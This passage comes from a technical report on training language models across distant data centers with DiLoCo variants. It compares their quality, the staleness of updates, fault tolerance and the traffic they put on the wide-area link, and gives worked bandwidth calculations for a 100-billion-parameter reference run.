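The score runs from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction. The server keeps a tensor unchanged if the score is above a threshold. If the score is negative, the server removes part of the component that points against the momentum. Between zero and the threshold, it turns the tensor slightly toward the momentum without changing its length. HeLoCo also uses the momentum to predict where the model will move next and starts each site from that prediction, because the model will have moved by the time the site returns its update.

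The researchers trained a 15-million-parameter model at five sites, each with text in a different language. In one experiment, the sites took between 0.74 and 7.50 seconds per step. The fastest site supplied 58.2% of all updates, with an average staleness of 0.72. The two slowest together supplied 12%, with average staleness of 14.4 and 16.5. Dynamic Local Updates brought each site's share to between 19% and 22% and lowered the average staleness to about 4, but it did not consistently improve the loss.

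A second set of experiments varied the sites' speeds. The three loss columns below compare runs on the same amount of data. The last column compares HeLoCo with synchronous DiLoCo after the same amount of time.

| Seconds per step at the five sites | HeLoCo | Asynchronous DiLoCo | Synchronous DiLoCo | HeLoCo's loss at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.50 | 7.03 | 6.62 | 1.8% lower |
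| 1, 1, 1, 1, 15 | 6.66 | 7.13 | 6.62 | 22.1% lower |
| 1, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.98 | 7.20 | 6.62 | 5.8% lower |
| 1, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 7.64 | 7.81 | 6.62 | 0.3% higher |

HeLoCo beat the uncorrected asynchronous version at every combination of speeds. Its largest gain over synchronous training, 22.1%, came when one very slow site would have held up four fast ones. HeLoCo therefore saves time when a few sites are slow, but on equal data, synchronous training did better in 9 of the 13 combinations. Al Asif and colleagues suggest that discarding very stale updates may sometimes be better than correcting them.

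### Decoupled DiLoCo: merging whatever is ready

In the designs above, the server merges updates one site at a time, which is what causes trouble with momentum. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a way to average several sites' work without making any of them wait. A central process called the syncer holds the merged model and the outer momentum. It handles one fragment at a time, as follows:

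1. Each site trains continuously. After every inner step it sends the syncer a short progress message with its step count and, for each fragment, the number of steps and tokens it has processed since it last received a merged version.
2. The syncer keeps its own step count and a timetable of fragments. When a fragment is due, it waits until at least $K$ sites have reported. $K$ is the quorum.
3. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for other sites to report. This extra wait is the grace window.
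4. It pulls the fragment from every site that has reported. Each site copies its parameters to ordinary memory after each step, so its chips can keep computing during the transfer.
5. It subtracts each site's values from the last merged version to get the outer gradients, averages them and runs the outer optimizer.
6. It sends the merged fragment to the sites, and each one overwrites its own version.

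In Google's experiments, the model had 24 fragments, $H$ was 24 and the overlap was two steps. At every step, one fragment left each site and another came back, with two in transit at a time. The quorum was normally 1, so a single working site could keep the run going.

The grace window has to fit into time that the sites would have spent computing anyway. The syncer has $\tau$ inner steps in which to gather the quorum and synchronize the fragment, and whatever is left over is the slack:

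$$T_{\text{slack}} = \tau\,T_{\text{step}} - (T_{\text{quorum}} + T_{\text{sync}}), \qquad T_{\text{grace}} \le \gamma\,T_{\text{slack}}$$

The safety margin $\gamma$ is less than 1. With the reference run's 10-second steps and an overlap of two steps, the syncer has 20 seconds. If the quorum takes 3 seconds and synchronization takes 9, the slack is 8 seconds, and a $\gamma$ of 0.75 allows a grace window of up to 6 seconds. A slower link lengthens synchronization and leaves less time for late sites. Running averages of the step time and quorum time let the syncer adjust the window as conditions change.

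Sites that have done more work count for more in the average. The weight of site $m$ for fragment $p$ is

$$w_{m,p} = \text{tokens}_{m,p} \times \frac{\text{tokens}_{m,p}}{\text{steps}_{m,p}}$$

Each site's weight is the amount of data it has processed multiplied by its data per step. Suppose one site has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps. A site with the same batch size that has completed only 12 steps gets half the first site's weight. A site that has completed all 24 steps, but with half the batch size because some of its chips had failed, gets a quarter.

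The developers also changed how the syncer averages outer gradients. Those from different sites are almost at right angles, so their plain average is shorter than any of them, only about 35% as long with eight sites. The syncer therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and multiplies the results, except in the embedding, the table that turns word pieces into numbers. With 16 sites and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 and on vision tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

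According to the paper, Decoupled DiLoCo never updates the model with a gradient from an older version of the parameters. The sites still use old information, because they train with their own version of a fragment while the merged one is on its way, and a site that has been interrupted comes back with an out-of-date model.

Another drawback is that two runs with the same settings can produce different models, because network delays and failures affect which sites join each merge. The syncer logs these events so the developers can replay a run exactly.

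### A site that stalls for three steps

The paper illustrates the method with two sites, three fragments, an interval of three steps and an overlap of two. The timeline below shows such a case with a quorum of 1, where site B stalls during steps 4 to 6. A merged fragment comes back two steps after the syncer pulls it.

| Step | Site A | Site B | Fragment due | Sites merged | Fragment returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
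| 1 | trains | trains | 1 | A and B | none |
| 2 | trains | trains | 2 | A and B | none |
| 3 | trains | trains | 3 | A and B | 1 |
| 4 | trains | stalled | 1 | A | 2 (B misses it) |
| 5 | trains | stalled | 2 | A | 3 (B misses it) |
| 6 | trains | stalled | 3 | A | 1 (B misses it) |
| 7 | trains | resumes and catches up | 1 | A, and B if it reports in time | 2 |
| 8 | trains | trains | 2 | A and B | 3 |

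Site A trains at every step. When site B resumes after its stall, it applies the three updates it missed. The stall lasted exactly one interval, so those updates include each fragment once and together replace B's entire model. The run loses only the training B would have done in those three steps.

With Streaming DiLoCo, site A could have kept training until the end of step 6. It would then have had to wait for the average for the fragment due at step 4, which B had not yet sent.

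### The mixed-hardware test

Google tested the quorum and the grace window with eight sites on two types of its TPU chips. One was the v5p, and the other is listed as the v5e in the paper's text but as the v6e in a caption. The slowest sites ran 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of artificial variation. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens in three ways. Goodput is the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful training steps.

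| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text tests, average | Vision tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | off | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 | off | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 | on | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With a quorum of 8, every merge waits for every site, as in Streaming DiLoCo, and the chips are idle 16% of the time. A quorum of 1 removes the waiting but damages the model, because the syncer usually merges just one site's work at a time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* likens a quorum of 1 to the earlier asynchronous method of Liu and colleagues. Adding the grace window brings more sites into each merge, and the scores recover without loss of goodput. The developers also found that the window worked better than a higher quorum when sites ran at different speeds.

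The text score with the grace window is 0.9 points higher than in the synchronous run, but this probably isn't a real advantage, because in a separate comparison, changing only how the developers divided the model into fragments moved the same average by a full point. The score on one vision test, MMMU, also remained well below the synchronous result, at 12.2 compared with 19.3. The drop without a grace window is too large to explain by the kind of variation seen when the fragments changed, so an operator who sets a low quorum should also leave enough slack for late sites to join.

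### Gossip instead of a central syncer

Decoupled DiLoCo depends on the syncer for every merge. Google runs the syncer on ordinary processors, which the developers consider highly stable, and divides it into one shard per site. Factored Gossip DiLoCo, by Koneputugodage and colleagues, has no central syncer. Sites can instead average with a randomly chosen partner rather than with everyone, which is known as gossip. With eight sites, one round of random pairing leaves on average about 43% of the squared disagreement between them.

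Each round can have two exchanges. At the start, every site sends its current parameters and immediately begins training from its own copy. The average arrives during training, and the site stores it for later. After $H$ steps, the site computes its outer gradient. It may then pause for the second exchange, averaging this gradient with a partner's. Finally, it applies the outer gradient to the averaged parameters from the first exchange.

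No update is stale in the sense used above, because each site completes its outer step before it starts the next round. But the sites start each round from slightly different models, which makes their outer gradients noisier.

Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at eight sites with $H = 100$ and simulated the share of time the chips would spend computing at two link speeds. The perplexities are for 30 billion tokens.

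| Parameters, exchanged in the background | Outer gradients, exchanged while sites wait | Perplexity | Computing at 100 Mbps | Computing at 200 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (DiLoCo) | all sites | 15.52 | 36% | 53% |
| pairs | pairs | 15.83 | 49% | 66% |
| all sites | none | 15.91 | 56% | 100% |
| all sites | pairs | 15.60 | 36% | 66% |

If all the sites average their parameters in the background and skip the second exchange, the chips stay fully busy at 200 megabits per second, with a small loss of quality. The researchers estimate that training on a trillion tokens at that speed would take 16 weeks, compared with 29 for DiLoCo. The quality gap grows with the number of sites. With 16 sites and 10 billion tokens, this version reached a perplexity of 21.39, compared with 19.99 for DiLoCo.

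Gossip reduces the time sites spend waiting for data on a slow link, and a failed exchange weakens the averaging without stopping the round. But the sites still train in rounds of equal length, so a site with slow chips can hold up the others. Decoupled DiLoCo handles unequal speeds directly. Its syncer also always holds a single merged model, whereas gossip produces its final model by averaging the sites' separate copies.

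### Which messages each design sends

| Design | Message | From and to | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous DiLoCo and HeLoCo | whole outer gradient | site to server | when that site finishes its inner steps |
| | whole model | server to site | after the server applies the update and any grace period ends |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | progress message | site to syncer | after every inner step |
| | one fragment of parameters | site to syncer | when the syncer pulls it, after the quorum and grace window |
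| | one fragment of outer gradients | between syncer shards | during the merge |
| | one merged fragment | syncer to all connected sites | after the outer step |
| | whole model and inner optimizer records | site to site | when a site rejoins after a long failure |
| Factored Gossip DiLoCo | whole set of parameters | between pairs or among all sites | from the start of each round, during training |
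| | whole outer gradient, or part of it | between pairs | at the end of each round, while sites wait; one version omits it |

A progress message contains a step count, two counts per fragment, and the progress the sender has recorded for every other process. With 24 fragments, the counts come to a few hundred bytes.

The size and timing of fragment messages depend on how the operator divides the model. If fragments consist of whole layers and the model has fewer layers than there are steps in the interval, some steps have no fragment due. Decoupled DiLoCo instead sorts the tensors by size and adds each one to whichever fragment is smallest so far. Every step then has a fragment due, and most fragments are about the same size. In its 5- and 9-billion-parameter models, the embedding has a fragment to itself, which is much larger than the others.

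In Decoupled DiLoCo, the placement of the syncer's shards determines which messages cross the wide-area link. If each shard runs at its own site, the parameter fragments stay local and the shards exchange outer gradients over the link, at four bits per number if the operator compresses them. Google's bandwidth estimates fit this layout, since they model the traffic as a ring exchange between data centers. If the whole syncer runs at one site, the other sites' fragments cross the link in both directions.

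## Checking that the method works at the size required

A run that needs a wide-area link will probably train a larger model than most of those described so far. Controlled comparisons, which train the same model on the same data with and without frequent synchronization, go up to about 10 billion parameters. Runs over real long-distance links go up to 72 billion, but the largest has no matching data-parallel run, so it can't show how much infrequent synchronization hurt the model's performance.

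### Loss as models grow

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how DiLoCo's quality depends on model size and the number of sites. The Google researchers trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters at one, two, four or eight sites, with $H = 30$ and 20 tokens of text per parameter. For each combination they searched for the best batch size and step sizes, so that poor settings would not put either method at a disadvantage. A search would have taken too much compute at 4 and 10 billion parameters, so they used settings predicted from the smaller models. The table gives the final loss for five of the model sizes.

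| Parameters | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, 1 site | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

With eight sites, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than data-parallel training's for the smallest model and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. With two sites, DiLoCo's loss fell below data-parallel training's at 2.4 billion parameters and stayed slightly lower for larger models.

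DiLoCo with one site saves no communication and only adds the outer optimizer, yet it beat data-parallel training at every size. Some of DiLoCo's good results therefore come from the outer momentum, which an operator with a single large site could use too. Splitting the 2.4-billion-parameter run among eight sites raised the loss by 1.5% compared with the one-site version.

With four sites, the gap to data-parallel training stopped narrowing. It was about 0.3% at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues had fitted a curve to the results up to 2.4 billion:

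$$L(N) \approx A\,N^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $N$ the number of parameters. Data-parallel training has $A = 18.129$ and $\alpha = -0.0953$, and DiLoCo with four sites has $A = 19.762$ and $\alpha = -0.0992$. DiLoCo's curve starts higher but falls faster, and the two curves cross at about 4 billion parameters. In the real runs, four-site DiLoCo still had the higher loss at 10 billion. Both curves also underestimate the loss at 10 billion by 3% to 4%, an error more than ten times the gap between the methods. An operator therefore can't use the curves to predict which method would do better at 100 billion.

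Differences this small also depend on the settings. When the researchers predicted the settings differently, one-site DiLoCo went from slightly better than data-parallel training to slightly worse at both 4 and 10 billion parameters.

### Bigger batches and fewer steps

When Charles and colleagues increased the batch size, loss rose quickly with data-parallel training but changed much less with DiLoCo. According to their fitted formulas, the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model is about 3.2 times as large for DiLoCo with two sites as for data-parallel training, and about 4.6 times as large with four.

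A larger batch means fewer steps, so an operator can use more chips at once and finish sooner. If the interval stays at 100 steps, cutting the steps to a third also cuts the exchanges to a third.

The study also found that above about 335 million parameters, the best outer step size depended on the number of sites and the interval but not on the size of the model, so an operator can save compute in a trial run by finding it on a small model and reusing it. Lengthening the interval from 5 steps to 300 raised the loss, but by less for larger models. The pattern also held in runs with 4 and 16 times as much text per parameter.

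For models of frontier size, the study simulates only training speed, not model quality. With $H = 100$, plain DiLoCo would need about 34 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time on a 405-billion-parameter model, compared with 324 for data-parallel training.

### Decoupled DiLoCo against data-parallel training

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tests the asynchronous method on models that handle both text and images. The comparisons below use eight sites and no simulated failures. Each score is the average of seven tests, in percent. The last row shows a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, so only 2.8 billion of its parameters are active at a time.

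| Model | Tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data-parallel | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
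| Mixture of experts | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The paper gives two different sets of averages for the 2-billion-parameter model at 26 billion tokens. The table uses the set that matches the individual test scores.

On text, the methods scored within a point of each other in every comparison. On vision, Decoupled DiLoCo trailed in all three shorter dense runs, and at 5 billion parameters it scored lower on all seven tests. The deficit may be partly noise, since changing how the 2-billion-parameter model was divided into fragments changed the vision average by a similar amount. The deficit also disappeared in the longer runs, which are closer to how developers train models for release.

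The mixture-of-experts result was less predictable because such models need a training term that spreads the work evenly among the experts, and each site could balance only its own share. The scores still held up, and the developers report similar results for a larger version with 3.8 billion active parameters.

Using more sites may still reduce quality. When the developers trained the 2-billion-parameter model at 16 sites instead of 8, the average text score barely changed, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. They expect this drop to be smaller with larger models and longer training.

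### The dispute over fine-tuning

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* reports that a model pretrained with DiLoCo learned conversation and other tasks poorly in later training. Nanochat is a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. The researchers used it to train a model of about 550 million parameters with eight workers, synchronizing every 100 steps in pretraining and every 30 in the later stages. They also pretrained a model with DiLoCo and then switched to data-parallel training. The scores after fine-tuning were:

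| Test | Data-parallel | DiLoCo | DiLoCo, then data-parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

MMLU questions have four options, so a score near 25% is no better than guessing. Switching to data-parallel training after pretraining did not help, so the problem probably arose during pretraining. The researchers suggest that the workers' internal representations drifted apart while they trained separately, and that averaging left the model with an incoherent mixture.

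The Google team replied in an appendix to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, pointing out that the nanochat model was already worse than its data-parallel counterpart after pretraining and arguing that fine-tuning does not close such a gap. The team then fine-tuned its own 5-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, in identical ways. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 35.4 on GSM8K, compared with 23.8 for data-parallel training, and 22.6 on HumanEval, compared with 22.0. It scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at 18.6 compared with 21.4.

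The size of nanochat's pretraining gap supports Google's explanation. The nanochat researchers put it at 0.15 to 0.20 in loss and say this agrees with the scaling-law study. But at 550 million parameters and eight sites, Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045. The longer interval probably explains part of the difference. The settings may explain more, because the nanochat team based them on a study that used AdamW alone inside each site, while nanochat also uses Muon, a newer optimizer.

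Google's test shows that DiLoCo pretraining doesn't always ruin a model for fine-tuning. It doesn't show what went wrong in the smaller model, because it used a model nine times as large and a different version of DiLoCo. An operator can check for the problem with little compute by fine-tuning a small trial model before committing to the full run.

### Runs over real links

The runs below used real long-distance connections. The figures for INTELLECT-1 come from *Covenant-72B* (2026), in which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues retested that run's published model alongside their own.

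| Run | Who took part | Parameters and tokens | Sites | Link at each site | Efficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | approved participants | 10 billion, 1 trillion | up to 14 | public internet | computing 82% of the time | MMLU 32.7% |
| Google's test run (2026) | one operator | 12 billion, tokens not given | 8 | 2–5 Gbps | about as fast as at one site | no scores given |
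| Covenant-72B (2026) | open to anyone | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | up to 20 | reported as 0.5 Gbps down, 0.11 up | computing 94.5% of the time | MMLU 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | operator and outside volunteers | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | up to about 60 outside machines, plus the operator's | at least 0.2 Gbps down | 63% of a centralized run's | training loss 2.41 |

Google's run is the closest precedent for a company that owns all its sites. It used one site in the Midwest, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and three in the West. Synchronizing a fragment took less than one training step, so the chips did not wait for it. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, although *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The run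 is good evidence that the links were fast enough, but without test scores it adds no evidence on quality.

Only approved contributors could help train INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on MMLU than Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 41.7% after training on twice as much text. Consilience's optimizer sends compressed updates at every step instead of synchronizing rarely. The model from Consilience's first run scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

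**Open participation.** Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs. At least 70 participants joined over its lifetime, each with eight or more of Nvidia's B200 chips, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. They used SparseLoCo with $H = 30$. Anyone could join, so a validator tested samples of the updates to see whether they lowered the loss, and chose which updates to include. When fewer participants turned up than planned, the developers held the inner step size steady for 13,500 steps to stretch the schedule. Later, when the loss leveled off, they cut the outer step size from 1 to 0.65.

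Covenant-72B compares well with two models trained in ordinary clusters. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, ahead of the 65-billion-parameter K2 at 65.5% and LLaMA-2-70B at 65.6%. On HellaSwag it scored 80.6%, behind their 82.9% and 84.3%. Both of those models were trained on more text, and all three used different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of SparseLoCo. After fine-tuning, Covenant-72B scored 67.4% on MMLU, so it did not collapse as the nanochat model had.

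The link speeds that Lidin and colleagues report seem inconsistent with their other figures. Each participant sends 64 of every 4,096 values, using 14 bits for each value and its position, or about 2 gigabytes for the whole model. Downloading 19 such messages at 500 megabits per second would take about 10 minutes, but the paper reports 70 seconds for the entire exchange. At 500 megabytes per second the download would take about 75 seconds, so the reported speeds may be in megabytes mislabeled as megabits. Until this is resolved, an operator copying the design should plan for a download speed of about 4 gigabits per second.

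Pluralis-8B, the model that *Agora* describes, was trained differently. Its developers split it into seven consecutive stages, and each machine held only one, so no participant had a full copy. Every 20 steps, machines holding the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters in the background. Machines also passed intermediate results between stages throughout training, which DiLoCo does not do over long links.

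The run lasted 40 days and used 330 outside machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. The operator, Pluralis, ran the first and last stages on its own machines and kept four more in each middle stage, so no stage depended on volunteers alone. The training loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run, a comparison that Covenant-72B lacks. The 63% efficiency figure measures text processed per unit of available computing power, so it isn't comparable with the other rows, which give the share of time spent computing.

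### How far this is from frontier training

A common estimate of training compute is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B. *Agora* reports that Meta's Llama 3 405B ran on 16,384 H100 chips and cites a 54-day stretch of its training. If the chips reached 40% of their peak speed, they performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in those 54 days, more than 60 times Covenant-72B's total. The largest sites have grown several times over since Llama 3 came out in 2024, so the gap between Covenant-72B and today's frontier models is probably greater.

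The reference run's model has 100 billion parameters, only a little more than Covenant-72B but ten times as many as the largest model in the controlled comparisons. The run's use of two sites is a point in its favor, since DiLoCo with two sites did at least as well as data-parallel training at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

Frontier developers' accounts of their own large clusters mostly describe synchronous training. Douillard describes keeping identical chips in near-perfect synchronization as the usual approach and calls it "highly effective for today's state-of-the-art models". Google's paper credits the company's Gemini team with an elastic form of synchronous training, in which a run continues with fewer chips after a failure. Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster also averages gradients across its buildings.

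For longer distances, a developer with enough money could keep synchronous training and buy dedicated fiber, as Epoch AI's design proposes. At the price Epoch AI estimates, DiLoCo's bandwidth savings would matter less to a frontier developer than its tolerance of slow and failed sites. The design isn't evidence that any developer has built such a network for training.

Google comes closest to claiming that low-communication training is ready for frontier use. Douillard calls Decoupled DiLoCo practical for "production-level" pretraining and supports this with the 12-billion-parameter run. Google does not say in either the announcement or the paper that it used the method to train a released model. Production use remains unconfirmed at Google and at other frontier developers.

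## Calculating the traffic a run will put on the link

An operator can estimate a run's traffic before training starts. The volume of each exchange depends on the model's size, the precision of the values and the pattern in which the sites exchange them. Dividing that volume by the time between exchanges gives the average rate, and dividing it by the link speed gives the length of each burst.

### Volume, mean rate and burst length

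In one exchange, each site sends

$$S = N\,b\,f$$

bits, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ is the number of bits per value, and $f$ is a factor for the exchange pattern, which is 1 for two sites. If the sites exchange every $H$ steps and a step takes $t_c$ seconds, the mean rate $R$ and the burst length $T$ on a link of speed $B$ are

$$R = \frac{S}{H\,t_c}, \qquad T = \frac{S}{B}$$

A site that sends at the full speed of the link has a peak-to-mean ratio of $B/R$. Splitting the model into fragments does not change $R$. The operator can calculate the burst length for one fragment by replacing $N$ with the number of parameters in that fragment.

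For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ includes the inactive parameters too. Douillard and colleagues estimated a step time of 20.1 seconds for DeepSeek v3. At that step time, sending all 671 billion parameters at four bits each with $H = 100$ would produce a mean rate of about 1.3 gigabits per second.

For sparse messages, $b$ is the average over all parameters, including those the site leaves out. For Covenant-72B's messages, $b$ is about 0.22 bits per parameter.

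### The factor for the exchange pattern

With two sites, the common patterns all have a factor of 1, because each site sends the equivalent of one full outer gradient and receives the same amount. The factor depends on the pattern when there are $M > 2$ sites.

**Direct exchange.** Each site sends its outer gradient separately to every other site, so $f = M - 1$. Shah and Blier propose using multicast, in which a site sends one stream and the network copies it wherever the routes to the recipients divide. Programmable chips at the network's edge would then add the incoming streams together, so each site would also receive only one. Together these would reduce $f$ to 1 in both directions. Multicast needs a coordinated network, which rules out the public internet. The chips also have to read the values to add them, so ordinary in-network addition won't work if the updates stay encrypted between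 sites.

**Ring.** The sites cut the outer gradient into $M$ equal chunks. Each site passes a chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After $M - 1$ rounds of this, each site holds the complete sum for one chunk. The sites then pass the finished chunks around the ring in another $M - 1$ rounds. AWS, in the documentation for its training chips, derives the volume of the second half in the same way, as $M - 1$ chunks of size $1/M$. Both halves together give

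$$f = \frac{2(M-1)}{M}$$

Nvidia's standard program for testing communication between GPUs also uses this factor, according to code quoted in *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

With a central syncer, an ordinary site sends one fragment and gets one back, so its factor is 1 regardless of the number of sites. If the whole syncer runs at one of the sites, that site exchanges fragments with the other $M - 1$ sites, so its factor is $M - 1$.

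| Pattern | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites | 16 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Ring | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Central syncer, ordinary site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Central syncer, host site | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Where the syncer runs can also change the precision of the values sent over the link. Google tested four-bit rounding only on the outer gradients that the syncer's shards exchange, not on the parameters that sites send to the syncer. An operator who runs the whole syncer at one site should therefore assume at least 16 bits per value until tests support fewer.

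The number of sites may change during a run. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's team tested borrowing idle chips on a simulated day-and-night cycle, which raised the number of sites from 4 to as many as 16. Going from 4 to 16 sites would increase each site's traffic by a quarter in a ring, while a site hosting a central syncer would have to send five times as much as before.

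### The reference run on a 400-gigabit link

The reference run trains a model with 100 billion parameters across two sites, with 10-second steps and $H = 100$. At 16 bits per value, a full exchange is 1,600 gigabits in each direction. The rates below are in gigabits per second.

| Method | Sent each time | Time between sends | Burst length | Mean rate | Peak-to-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
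| Data-parallel, 16-bit | 1,600 Gbit | 10 s | 4 s | 160 | 2.5 |
| DiLoCo, 16-bit | 1,600 Gbit | 1,000 s | 4 s | 1.6 | 250 |
| DiLoCo, 4-bit | 400 Gbit | 1,000 s | 1 s | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| Streaming, 4-bit, 100 fragments, full speed | 4 Gbit | 10 s | 0.01 s | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| Streaming, 4-bit, 100 fragments, paced | 4 Gbit | 10 s | 10 s | 0.4 | about 1 |

With data-parallel training, the link is busy for four seconds of every ten. With DiLoCo, it is busy for four seconds of every 1,000, so peak traffic is 250 times the average. That ratio also depends on the link speed, and would be only 100 on a link of 160 gigabits per second.

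Traffic sent in fragments is still uneven. A 4-gigabit fragment crosses this link in a hundredth of a second, and the link is then idle for the rest of the step. To even out the traffic, the operator also has to cap the sending rate at 0.4 gigabits per second, so that each fragment takes the whole step to send. This requires an overlap of at least one step.

A peak-to-mean ratio therefore means little without the averaging interval used for the peak. The paced and unpaced versions look the same in 10-second averages, but their peaks can differ by a factor of 1,000 in 10-millisecond averages.

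Over a day, each site would send about 1.7 petabytes with data-parallel training, 17 terabytes with 16-bit DiLoCo and 4.3 terabytes with either 4-bit method.

### What the calculation leaves out

The data-parallel figures assume that the sites compute while they send. If the sites stopped to wait for the data, each step would take 14 seconds, the mean would fall to 114 gigabits per second, and the ratio would rise to 3.5. For DiLoCo, waiting would add only 4 seconds to 1,000.

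Packet headers and encryption add roughly 7% to the volume with ordinary 1,500-byte packets in an encrypted tunnel, which would bring the 0.4 gigabits per second to about 0.43. Retransmitted packets add more.

The calculation also assumes that a site can fill the link. If transfers reach only 200 gigabits per second, DiLoCo's burst lasts 8 seconds and the ratio halves to 125, but the mean stays the same.

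The four-bit figures are simplest for two sites, because each can send its own rounded values and compute the sum locally. In a larger ring, sites also send partial sums, and the formula holds only if they round those to four bits too. Decoupled DiLoCo also averages lengths separately, which adds less than 0.05% to the traffic.

Sites may also run at different speeds. If the second site in the reference run took 12 seconds per step under an asynchronous method, it would send its 1,600 gigabits every 1,200 seconds, an average of 1.3 gigabits per second instead of 1.6.

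### Why the mean rate can be a poor guide to link speed

The simulation by Douillard and colleagues can be used to check these formulas, since it also used 100 billion parameters and $H = 100$, but with steps of 4.9 seconds. The table compares the calculated mean with the link speed needed in the simulation to keep the chips computing for a given share of the time, both in gigabits per second.

| Method | Calculated mean | Computing 50% of the time | 80% | 95% |
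|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 327 | 184 | 324 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 3.3 | 3.0 | 11 | 49 |
| Full Streaming DiLoCo | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Streaming DiLoCo needs a link about a third faster than the mean to reach 95%, while DiLoCo needs one about 15 times as fast because its chips wait through every burst. The mean is therefore a reasonable starting point for choosing a link only when sites spread out their traffic and compute while sending.

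The highest required speeds in the simulation's results are spaced about 21% apart (184, 222, 268, 324 and so on). The researchers probably tried a fixed series of speeds and recorded the first one that was fast enough, so a 20% difference between two entries may not be real.

### Fragments of unequal size

The reference run's 100 equal fragments are a simplification. Real models consist of tensors of very different sizes, so how the operator groups them into fragments affects how steady the traffic is. Google's team compared three ways of forming fragments for Decoupled DiLoCo.

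Grouping complete layers, as Streaming DiLoCo does, can leave some steps with nothing to send. Google's example uses an interval of five steps and a small model with an embedding and two layers of six tensors each. The model has three fragments, so the run sends nothing at steps 2 and 4.

A larger model also produces uneven traffic. Suppose the reference run used 36 equal fragments, as in the simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model. Each fragment would be about 11 gigabits, and one would be due every two or three steps. Sending each in one step would produce a peak of 1.1 gigabits per second, 2.8 times the mean. Sending each over nearly three steps would make the traffic almost level and stay within the recommended maximum overlap of five steps.

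**Individual tensors.** The operator can instead assign individual tensors to fragments in rotation. With nine tensors and three fragments, the first fragment gets tensors 1, 4 and 7, the second gets 2, 5 and 8, and the third gets 3, 6 and 9. This gives enough pieces to send something at every step, but the fragments can differ greatly in size.

**Balanced tensors.** Google's preferred method adds each tensor, largest first, to the smallest fragment so far. Suppose five tensors of sizes 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 have to go into two fragments. The 8 and the 7 go into separate fragments, the 6 joins the 7, and the 5 joins the 8. Both fragments now total 13, so adding the 4 makes them 17 and 13. The best possible division is 15 and 15, with the 8 and 7 together. The method's largest fragment is provably never more than 4/3 the size of the largest fragment in the best possible division. If every fragment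 has the same time to cross the link, the peak rate is also at most 4/3 of the peak rate under that division.

In Google's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, no method produced a clearly better model. Balanced fragments had the lowest average score on text, 54.4 compared with 55.3 for layers and 55.4 for tensors, and the highest on vision, 37.6 compared with 35.5 and 35.8. The team therefore chose balanced fragments for their steadier traffic.

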